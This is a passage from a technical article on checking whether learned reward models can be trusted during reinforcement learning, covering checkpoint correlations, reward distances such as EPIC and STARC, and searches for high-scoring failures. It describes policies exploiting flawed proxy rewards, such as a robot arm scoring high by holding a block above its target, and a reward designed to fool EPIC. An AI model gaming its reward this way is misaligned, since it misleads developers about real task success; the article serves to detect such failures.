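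The best evidence for the weights comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, in which Ackermann and colleagues used the weights without flattening them. The original reward model lost accuracy as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell. Three rounds using the weights brought the policy close to the optimum.

### Labelling fresh rollouts at checkpoints

The direct method is to sample new answers from the current policy and ask people to compare them, but Ackermann and colleagues consider this costly and slow. Using new answers without new human labels seems to be a poor substitute, judging by their test of a method called RLP-SPG. It samples ten answers to each prompt, groups them by meaning, and treats an answer from the largest group as better than one from another group. It did worse than plain PPO in three of four comparisons, although they wrote their own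 version because they found no public code.

To check a reward during training, developers can save the policy at intervals, run each saved version on the same tasks, and record both the proxy reward and the task metric. A drop in the correlation between the two is not, on its own, a good reason to stop training, because the correlation can fall simply because the policy succeeds more often. Suppose successful attempts score 0.3 higher than failed ones on average, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2. When the policy succeeds half the time, the correlation is 0.60. When it succeeds 98% of the time, the correlation is 0.21, although the reward separates successes from failures as well as before.

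The correlation coefficient can also fail to reveal a problem because it doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. If training teaches the policy a habit that adds 0.2 to every score and changes nothing else, the mean score rises by 0.2 while the success rate stays the same and the correlation remains at 0.60.

Comparing averages avoids both problems. If the straight-line relationship in the base policy's data still held, the two returns would change together:

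$$\Delta J_{\text{task}}\approx r\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}\,\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}$$

For the block-placing arm, the slope on the right is about 1.25. Training raised the progress score by 0.40, so the task return should have risen from 0.20 to about 0.69, but it fell to 0. Some shortfall is normal because success can't exceed 100%, but a task metric that falls while the proxy rises is a clear warning. In the computer-use experiments, this kind of comparison revealed the unconfirmed 25-point rise under CUAJudge.

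Small samples limit all of these measurements. A correlation of 0.8 from 50 episodes has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.88, for roughly normal data. A policy that fails 5% of the time has a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, chance of completing 60 rollouts without a failure, so 60 straight successes don't rule out a failure rate near 5%. Developers need about 80 rollouts at each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 80% to 60%, and about 385 at each to detect a fall from 50% to 40%. Testing ten checkpoints at the 5% significance level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent.

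Scoring a rollout takes little compute, so developers can score thousands, label a random subset, and use the scores to estimate the mean task metric more precisely. Each label then gives about as much precision as 1/(1 − r²) labels would without the scores, where r is the on-policy correlation. That is about 2.8 labels for a correlation of 0.8, but only about 1.05 for a correlation of 0.21.

### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

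In a simulator or benchmark, developers may have a trusted reward to compare directly with the learned one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance for this purpose, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which requires no policy training.

A plain correlation can understate how good a learned reward is, because some differences between rewards don't affect which policy is best. The main example is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from state s to state s′. Φ can be any function of the state, such as how close the block is to the square. Over a long episode, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the policy's actions.

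EPIC removes shaping by converting each reward R to

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently from distributions that the developers choose. Raising Φ(s) lowers the first term and raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so shaping drops out. The distance then comes from the Pearson correlation ρ between the two converted rewards, over a chosen set of transitions called the coverage distribution:

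$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones, and a correlation of 0.98 gives 0.1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that optimizing the learned reward instead of the trusted reward R loses at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

in true return. K is at least the largest ratio between how often either reward's optimal policy makes a transition and how often the coverage distribution includes it. It plays the part that the largest weight W plays in importance weighting, and it causes the same trouble. Suppose every trusted reward is +1 or −1, so that no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ) anyway. The bound rules nothing out until the distance is below 1/(8K). With K = 1, that takes a correlation of at least 0.97. With K = 1,000, the correlation has to be within about 0.00000003 of 1.

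EPIC did better in practice than this suggests. Gleave and colleagues measured four learned rewards in a simulated maze, where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal, and then trained policies on each one. They added a reward called Mirage, designed to fool EPIC. It equals the true reward except near one spot far from the agent's usual path, where it is higher than at the goal. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2, and values closer to zero are better.

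| Reward | Distance, random policy's data | Distance, expert's data | Distance, mixed data | Trained policy's true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

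The four learned rewards rank in the same order whichever data is used to compute the distance, and the two closest to the true reward trained much better policies. But Mirage looks better than all four on the random policy's data and practically identical to the true reward on the expert's data. Its flaw showed up only in the mixed data, where the expert gets past the wall and the random policy then strays from the path. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. This is sound advice, but following it requires some idea of where a policy might go.

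The adversarial rewards show how a reward can depend on the policy it was fitted with. The method trains a reward and a policy together, and the resulting policies performed well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards performed very poorly. The rewards were apparently reasonable on the transitions the original policies made but wrong on others.

The EPIC distance samples the states before and after a step independently, so it evaluates the learned reward on transitions that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is inaccurate on transitions so far outside its training data. It instead proposes DARD, a distance that accounts for how the environment actually moves from one state to the next.

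In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticize EPIC's guarantee for scaling with the size of the rewards instead of the range of returns that policies can achieve. Under their family of distances, a change of policy that doesn't lower the learned reward can reduce the true return, as a share of that range, by at most a fixed multiple of the distance. They also prove a matching lower limit on the worst case, so a large distance means that some such change would be harmful. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance.

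Estimating these distances from samples is harder. In a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance of about 0.90 between two rewards whose true distance was 0. Their estimate for a reward with its sign reversed was 1.71. The estimates put the rewards in the right order but were too inaccurate for a developer to set a pass mark. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when the data contain few of the possible transitions.

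The larger obstacle is that these distances require a trusted reward for comparison. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them for datasets that include the true reward, but Gleave and colleagues say the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward models trained with different methods or data, since a large group that agrees is more likely to be right. But models trained on the same human comparisons may also agree because they share the same mistake.

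*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a reward with a person's preferences instead of with a trusted reward. It is a rank correlation between the person's preferences over sets of attempts and the order implied by the reward. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) tests it as feedback for people adjusting eight reward weights by hand, and adapts it into a loss for training reward models. Like any correlation, the coefficient covers only the attempts that somebody chose to rank.

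### Pilot runs and searches for high-scoring failures

The most direct test is to train a policy on the learned reward and observe what it does. If the policy fails, though, it is unclear whether the reward or the optimization caused the failure. Gleave and colleagues point out that a bad reward can also appear to succeed because its mistakes don't matter in the test environment. If people prefer A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the policy goes to A and looks perfect. If A becomes unavailable after deployment, the policy goes to C, the worst of the three.

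A short pilot run takes less compute than full training, but it can miss a decline that appears only with more optimization, like the one in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Developers can record how far the pilot policy moved from the base policy, or how high its proxy reward climbed, and treat anything beyond that as untested. They can also run the pilot with a weaker penalty than they plan to use later, so that it moves further from the base policy than the real run should.

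Searching the existing data for mistakes takes even less effort. Scoring a record takes far less effort than labelling it, so developers can score everything and label only the highest-scoring records. For the block-placing arm, the top 1% of stored moments by progress score all show the block held above the square, and all of them are failures. Watching a dozen of those clips would have revealed the fault despite the correlation of 0.85. With 10,000 independent records from the three-state example, labelling 100 at random finds state C about 10% of the time. Labelling only the ten highest-scoring records finds it unless the data contain no C, which happens in about one in 22,000 datasets.

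Evaluators have to create failures that are missing from the data. An operator can hold the block in front of the camera at various heights, or return the arm to its home position with the block still on the table, and check the network's output. In a simulator, an algorithm can search for states with a high proxy reward and a low true reward. Language-model developers can sample many more answers per prompt than usual and read the ones the reward model scores highest.

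A search for failures that finds none is hard to interpret, because the trained policy may behave in ways that the people searching didn't think to check. Sixty harmless examples from such a search therefore don't limit the policy's failure rate, whereas sixty rollouts without a failure give an approximate upper limit because the policy itself produced them.

### What to report with an offline correlation

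A useful report of an offline correlation states:

- The unit of each data point (a moment, an episode, a policy or a reward model), with the type of coefficient, the number of independent episodes and a confidence interval.
- Which policies produced the data, how many of their attempts failed, whether any of the data also trained the reward, and how many candidate rewards the developers compared before choosing this one.
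- The correlation within each task or prompt, and among episodes of similar length, beside the pooled figure.
- How well the data cover the behaviour that training will favour. Before training, this could be the number of records in the top 1% of scores and the share of them that succeeded. Afterwards, it could be the effective sample size for the trained policy.
- The change in both the mean proxy reward and the mean task metric after optimization, with the number of trials, the search method and the distance from the base policy.
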